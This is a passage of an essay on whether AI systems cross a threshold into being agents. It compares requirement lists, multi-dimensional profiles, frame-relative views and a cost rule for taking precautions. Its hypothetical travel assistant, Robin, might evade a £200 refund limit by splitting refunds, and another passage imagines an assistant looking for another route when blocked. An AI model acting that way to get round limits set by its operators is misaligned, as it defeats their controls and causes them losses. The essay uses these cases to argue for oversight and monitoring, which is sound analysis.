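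A good agent description can even make it harder for people to escape responsibility. Someone who knows that their dog looks for gaps in the fence can't excuse its escape by saying that it wanted to get out. A company that knows from tests that its assistant looks for another route when the first one fails can't reasonably claim that nobody could have foreseen this. A company that insists its assistant is only a tool may find it easier to say that it had no reason to expect anything unusual.

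This reply doesn't fully answer Timaite and Castelle's objection, which is partly about how the public will react. Readers may draw the wrong conclusion from a headline even if engineers use the word carefully. It helps to name the people involved in the same sentence as the system. For example, "The assistant issued 400 wrong refunds after the travel company gave it unlimited access to payments" is as useful for prediction as "The assistant issued 400 wrong refunds", and readers can also see whom to ask about it.

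## Whether there is a single threshold

If one test could sort the travel company's software into agents and everything else, the company could supervise the agents closely and leave the rest alone. Researchers disagree about whether such a test is possible. Some list requirements that every agent must meet. Others treat agency as a matter of degree, either on one scale or on several. Agency could also be a cluster of properties that often occur together, none of them essential.

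### Lists of requirements

AI researchers use the word "agent" for very different things. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, notes that at one conference, one paper used it for language models that worked together on medical decisions and another for programs that learned tasks such as hide and seek. Bent sets three minimum requirements for an agent. It must make lasting changes to its environment that others can observe. It must pursue goals through plans with several steps, adjusting the plans to circumstances. It must also keep a picture of its environment from one interaction to the next. A simple chatbot fails, but a standard robot vacuum passes, since it cleans, returns to its charger and stores a map. Bent then rates systems that pass on five dimensions.

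Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, requires an agent to have five elements, each at least in part: perception, lasting commitments, limits on what the system may do, feedback, and a way of weighing what matters at the moment. The last is the most unusual. For example, a personal assistant might notice a critical warning from a system at its user's workplace, some messages about a school event, and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. The warning should normally come first, but the messages should take priority if they say that the user's child is on the way to hospital. A thermostat fails this requirement because its switching point is fixed. Ferreira's account is theoretical and reports no experiments.

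Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose only one requirement and don't claim that meeting it is enough. They sort systems into three classes. A Class I system has no memory and passes its input on, perhaps louder or quieter and with some noise. A Class II system can have a memory and can transform its input into something quite different, but always by the same rule. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes because of what the system has done before. If *I* is the input, *R* the output and *ε* random noise, the first two classes are:

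*Class I: R(t) = α(t) × I(t) + ε(t)*

*Class II: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)*

Here *α* is a gain that doesn't depend on the input, and *T* is a fixed transformation. Only Class III systems can be agents, so people can rule a system out before they agree on a full definition.

The classes are harder to apply than they look. Kagan and his co-authors list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch on and off, in Class II. Someone who knew the rule of a Class I system could work out its input from its output, apart from the noise. But we can't work out whether a room is at 12°C or 17°C from the fact that the boiler is on, so an on/off thermostat seems to belong in Class II. Neither class allows agency, so thermostats don't count as agents either way. A language model is harder to classify. Its frozen weights apply one fixed rule to every input, which suggests Class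 II, but if we count the conversation so far as part of the rule, the rule changes with every reply, which suggests Class III.

A stricter list comes from Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*. Their agent must build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. For example, someone deciding whether to walk to campus might value the exercise at +5 and getting wet at −10. If there is a 0.8 chance of rain, walking is worth:

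*0.8 × (5 − 10) + 0.2 × 5 = −3*

An agent should take the bus if it expects more than −3 from doing so.

A robot vacuum that passes Bent's test fails this one if it only turns when it meets an obstacle. It would also fail Kagan and his co-authors' condition if its rule never changed, and Bent describes the standard model as unable to improve with experience. The lists agree about clear cases such as rocks and people, but they disagree about the unclear cases, where a list is needed.

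The lists may differ because they serve different purposes, so one needn't be right and the others wrong. Knowing a list's purpose makes it easier to judge. Bent wants researchers to be able to compare AI systems, and a vacuum cleaner is worth including in the comparison. Adlam and colleagues want to know whether a purely quantum system could deliberate as people do, and they accept that other fields may need other concepts.

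### One scale or several

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) describes four characteristics of increasing agency rather than defining agency as something a system either has or lacks. These are achieving a goal without detailed instructions, affecting the world without a person in between, acting as if designed for a particular measurable objective, and planning over a long period. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) likewise describes a spectrum. It runs from passive systems that act only on direct input, to systems that respond in set ways, to systems that anticipate what people need, to systems that operate independently.

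Engineers rate self-driving cars on a single scale, from level 0 (the human does all the driving) to level 5 (the car does all of it everywhere). Such a scale is convenient, but *Active Inference* (2026), a proposal for describing agency in AI systems, argues that levels like these oversimplify, because even autonomy has several dimensions. Wissuchek and Zschech divide their own spectrum into eight dimensions.

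*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates a Go program, a chatbot without tools, a 2024 language model with tools, and a self-driving car on four scales, each from 0 to 5. These ratings can show what a single scale would hide. Autonomy is how far a system can act without direction, and efficacy is how much it can affect its environment. Goal complexity is how complicated its goals can be, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do.

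| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't add these ratings up. If we did, the car would get 14 and Claude 13, so the car would seem to be more of an agent. If we counted generality twice, they would tie at 16, and if we counted it three times, Claude would score higher, 19 to 18. The ranking therefore depends on how much weight we give generality, even when the systems stay the same. Adding also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as big as the step from 3 to 4, and that a step in autonomy counts as much as one in generality.

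Even the efficacy rating alone combines how much a system can change its environment with what kind of environment it is. A program with complete control of a simulation scores 3, and so does a robot that can make only small changes to the physical world. Someone assessing the risk of injury would want to know which kind of system had received the score.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung avoids the problem of weights. His profile has five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning, and acting for reasons. For him, one system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Otherwise, we can only say that each is more of an agent in certain respects. Applied to the four scales in the table, this rule ranks three of the six pairs of systems. Claude ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the car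 ranks above AlphaGo.

Profiles don't remove all the disagreement. Dung says a language model without tools lacks even minimal autonomy, because it does nothing until someone prompts it, and even minimal efficacy, because it only produces text. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for both. They count how independently it works out a reply and the reply's influence on the reader. Someone comparing ratings from different profiles should first check that words like "autonomy" mean the same thing in each.

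These accounts also set a minimum below which a system isn't an agent. For Dung, a system with no goals isn't an agent because there is nothing for it to plan or pursue independently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also exclude systems with no goals, as well as those that can't influence their environment. Bent and Ferreira also recognise degrees of agency above their minimum requirements. So those who propose lists and those who propose profiles mostly agree that there is a minimum and disagree about how high to set it.

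### A cluster with nothing essential

Wittgenstein pointed out that board games, ball games and solitary card games share no single feature that makes them all games. They resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do. The same might be true of agents. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) comes close to this view. It suggests giving up the search for a standard definition and instead describing biological, social, abstract and artificial agents by dimensions that can each be more or less developed.

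A strict version of the cluster view might count a system as an agent if it has at least seven of our ten properties. There are 176 combinations that qualify, and two agents might share only four properties. We could then infer little about which properties a system has from knowing that it is an agent.

The view is more useful if the properties support one another, because finding some of them is then evidence for the rest. Some of the properties do support one another. *Agency from a causal perspective* points out that an agent that doesn't persist can't coherently pursue a goal. Memory helps a system avoid repeating an action that failed, and resources let it keep going long enough to try another. Evolution has usually put all of these together in animals, but engineers can separate them. A chatbot may have a huge store of information but can act only by producing text, and the Bitcoin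 network draws electricity worth billions of dollars but can't plan. Finding several of the properties is therefore better evidence for the rest in an animal than in software.

The cluster view may describe how people use the word "agent", but for our purposes a system must have a goal. Without one, it has nothing to adapt towards, so describing it as an agent wouldn't be useful, even if it had the other eight properties. Having a goal isn't sufficient, though, since a ball in a bowl also has one in the weak sense.

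### Relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that every answer to the question "Is this an agent?" depends on choices that somebody made before asking it. Their argument has six steps:

1. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal.
2. We can't say what belongs to a system until we choose a boundary.
3. We can't say whether it is the source of its actions until we choose which causes to consider.
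4. We can't say whether it has a goal until we choose which goals count as meaningful.
5. We can't say whether it adapts until we choose which changes in behaviour count.
6. Therefore, we can't say whether it is an agent until we have made all four choices, which together form a frame.

The step about boundaries is easy to accept but doesn't prove much. Deciding whether a blind person's stick is part of the person seems to settle which system we are asking about, not whether that system is an agent. Abel and his co-authors anticipate this reply and say their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone.

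To illustrate the source of action, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall falling after a wrecking ball hits it. The energy that moved the wall came from the ball and its operator. In a model that left both out, the wall would seem to have fallen by itself. Whether the wall is the source of its own motion therefore depends on the model, as it also does under the causal definition of agents. But a model without the wrecking ball would be bad at predicting when walls fall, which is a good reason to reject it.

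The step about goals has the most support. Abel and his co-authors note that a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C could have the goal of setting the room to 20°C, and that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. These examples illustrate a point we have already seen, that some goal fits any deterministic system.

The step about adaptation depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat adapts whenever it turns the boiler on or off if any change in output counts, but never adapts if only a change in its rule counts. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to. Our definition narrows the choice by requiring the change to help the system towards a goal, but it leaves open whether switching on a boiler is a change of behaviour or part of the same behaviour.

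The conclusion follows, but the answer may still be the same in every reasonable frame, even if we always need a frame to state it. An agent needs all four properties, so a boulder that never adapts in any reasonable frame is not an agent in any of them. A person planning a holiday may have all four properties in every reasonable frame. The choice of frame matters only for systems between these two cases.

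Abel and his co-authors also call the choices arbitrary, but a choice need not be arbitrary. Suppose a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 5 km/h while the train travels at 100 km/h. Her speed is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Neither figure is arbitrary. We should use the first to predict whether she will spill her coffee when she bumps into the next passenger, and speeds relative to the track to predict how badly the train would hurt a person it hit there. A speed limit of 120 km/h is also a sharp threshold, although it applies only to speeds relative to the track.

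Something similar may be possible for agency. Abel and his co-authors suggest we could choose frames by how well they predict or explain a system's behaviour. If one boundary predicts a firm's deliveries and another doesn't, we have a reason to use the first when we want to know about deliveries.

The comparison with velocity is limited because nobody has a formula for converting a verdict about agency from one frame to another, whereas we can convert a speed relative to the train into a speed relative to the track by adding 100 km/h. Abel and his co-authors also don't yet have a precise definition of a frame. Two people who use different frames may therefore find it hard to tell whether they disagree about the system or only about the frame. They can at least state their choices and test the predictions that follow.

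Kagan and colleagues object that if agency depends on a frame, it belongs to the observer's perspective and not to the system. The train example suggests otherwise. The train's speed depends on a frame, but the train still has to do something to reach 100 km/h, and no observer can make it do so by choosing a different description. Kagan and colleagues' classes also depend on choices, since a language model can be in Class II or Class III depending on what we count as its rule.

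### A thousand small changes

Even if everyone used the same frame, a threshold would face an old puzzle. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so it seems that we could take away every grain but one and still have a heap. Philosophers call this the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. Now suppose that engineers turn a thermostat into an assistant that manages a whole building. They do it through 1,000 small changes, such as an extra sensor, a slightly longer memory, or one more way to respond to a fault. The argument runs:

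1. The thermostat is not an agent.
2. If a system is not an agent, one small change won't make it one.
3. There are 1,000 small changes between the thermostat and the assistant.
4. Therefore, the assistant is not an agent.

We could also start with the assistant, say that no small change turns an agent into a non-agent, and conclude that the thermostat is an agent. The two arguments can't both be right, so something is wrong with the claim about small changes.

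The claim that no one small change turns a non-agent into an agent can seem true of every change in a series and still be false. Suppose that a series of 1,000 changes crosses a sharp line, and we have no idea where. We can be 99.9 per cent confident that any particular change doesn't cross the line, but one of them must. Someone who thinks that agency comes in degrees can say instead that every change makes the system slightly more of an agent, and that the differences add up.

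A requirement can draw a sharp line without making much difference to how we predict a system's behaviour. Supporters of requirement lists might point to Class III, which has a sharp boundary because a system's rule either can change with its history or can't. But a controller whose rule shifted very slightly each year would belong to Class III, and we would predict its behaviour today in the same way as before. Bent acknowledges a similar difficulty, because two AI systems with much the same design can differ in whether they meet the minimum requirements, depending on details of how people build and use them.

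The heap argument is a reason to distrust any claim that one small change turns a mere mechanism into an agent. It doesn't show that thermostats and AI assistants are alike. Many countries let people vote at 18, although nobody becomes much wiser on that birthday. The rule is still useful because it gives a clear answer, and because most people well above that age differ from most people well below it.

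### Where the agent description starts to win

The best candidate for a threshold that isn't just a convention is the point at which describing a system as an agent predicts its behaviour better than describing its mechanism. Dung sets a similar minimum, saying that a system has goals if attributing them to it helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour. A chess program meets this condition because thinking "it wants to capture the queen" helps its opponent predict its moves. A pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state of the world. Dung holds that these goals are real patterns in behaviour, not inventions of the observer. He expects some borderline cases but thinks an account of agency should give a definite answer for most things.

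This line can be sharp even when the systems on either side are very similar. Suppose each delivery robot in a series can get round one more kind of obstacle than the last. We can predict a robot's moves from a list of its usual reactions or from its destination. The list correctly predicts 95 per cent of moves for a robot that can't get round any obstacles, but loses 3 percentage points for each kind added, because the robot has more ways to move. The destination correctly predicts 60 per cent at first and gains 2 points each time, because the robot reaches its destination more reliably.

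| Kinds of obstacle | Correct from the list of reactions | Correct from the destination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 60% |
| 6 | 77% | 72% |
| 7 | 74% | 74% |
| 8 | 71% | 76% |
| 12 | 59% | 84% |

Once there are eight kinds of obstacle, the destination becomes the better basis for predicting what the robot will do. The robot doesn't change dramatically at that point, and choosing the wrong description lowers our accuracy by only 5 percentage points. With twelve kinds, it lowers our accuracy by 25 points. The threshold is sharp, but choosing the wrong description matters more the further we are from it.

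The threshold also depends on the available mechanical descriptions and the conditions of the test. If an engineer wrote a better list that lost only 1 point for each kind of obstacle, the destination wouldn't become a better guide than the list until there were twelve kinds. The same robot could also be on one side of the threshold in a warehouse and on the other in a crowded street. We can use the threshold to decide when to start predicting from goals, but not how carefully to prepare for what the system might do.

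### Preparing for a strategic response

Someone deciding whether to take precautions needs to know how bad each kind of mistake would be. The following rule is an illustration of how to include those costs, not an established test of agency. Let *p* be the probability that the system will respond strategically, meaning that it will change what it does in order to get round a measure that stands in its way. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, when we take precautions against a system that wouldn't have done this. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, when we take none and it does. If the precautions work, the expected costs are:

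*Treat it as an agent: (1 − p) × F*

*Don't treat it as an agent: p × M*

The first cost is lower when:

*p > F / (F + M)*

If a miss would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, we should treat the system as an agent whenever *p* is above 0.1. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5.

Suppose the travel company wants to block its assistant, Robin, from issuing refunds above £200 but isn't sure whether Robin would get round the limit by splitting a large refund into several small ones. Extra checks would cost £1,000 if they turned out to be unnecessary. If Robin did split refunds, the company would lose £9,000 without the checks. The company should therefore pay for them if the probability that Robin would split refunds is above 0.1. If tests suggest a probability of 0.2, the expected cost of a false alarm is £800 and that of a miss is £1,800, so the checks are worthwhile.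 If they would prevent only half of the loss, they would save £4,500 instead of £9,000. The cut-off would then rise to about 0.18, and the checks would only just be worthwhile.

A small charity that used the same assistant to suggest thank-you letters might reasonably take no precautions, even if it agreed with the travel company about what the assistant is and how it works. The cut-off depends on the costs, so neither 0.1 nor 0.5 is the point at which agency begins.

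The probability in this rule concerns something we can observe. We can use tests to better estimate how likely Robin is to split a refund, even if we can't agree on whether Robin is an agent. The rule can still fail if the estimate is bad. Tests with small refunds may be weak evidence of what Robin would do with large ones, and we have hardly any evidence of how a system would respond to an obstacle if it has never faced one.

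People who govern AI systems often need more than two levels of precaution. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that occasional reviews may be enough for a system that can perform only a single task by itself, while a highly autonomous system may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to take over. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that rates how far a system's behaviour shows intention. The lowest rating for purpose goes to systems that merely react, and the highest goes to those that sustain their own goals across different settings. The levels serve as thresholds for managing risk. Such thresholds can be useful even if they don't mark a natural boundary, as long as the people who set them explain which risks they had in mind.

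### The ten properties in six systems

Comparing particular systems also requires a fixed frame. In the table, the firm includes its employees, and the market includes its traders and trading rules. The language is its words and grammar, without its speakers. Bitcoin is the running network, without the owners of its machines, and the AI system is a model with its tools and stored notes. A question mark means the entry is contested because another reasonable frame or definition would change it.

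In the goals row, "target" means a set value, like a thermostat's, and "aim" means an outcome the system represents. In the adaptation row, "fixed" means the system responds to changed conditions only by a built-in rule.

Counting the entries marked "yes" would be a poor way to rank the systems. The language has a memory and descendants, which the thermostat lacks, but the thermostat has a target temperature, so we can predict that it will oppose a draught from an open window. The language has no comparable target. Only the firm and the AI system have entries suggesting that they would try a new method when the usual one fails, and most of those entries are contested.

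| Property | Thermostat | Firm | Market | Language | Bitcoin | Tool-using AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Yes | Yes? | Weak? | Weak? | Yes? | Yes? |
| Persistence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Component replacement | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? |
| Sensing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? | Weak | Yes |
| Memory | Weak? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Actuator | Yes | Yes | Weak? | No? | Weak? | Yes |
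| Resource acquisition | No | Yes | Weak? | No | Yes? | No? |
| Goal | Target | Aim? | Weak? | No? | Target | Aim? |
| Adaptation | Fixed | Yes | No? | No? | Fixed | Yes? |
| Reproduction | No | Weak? | No | Yes | Yes? | Weak? |
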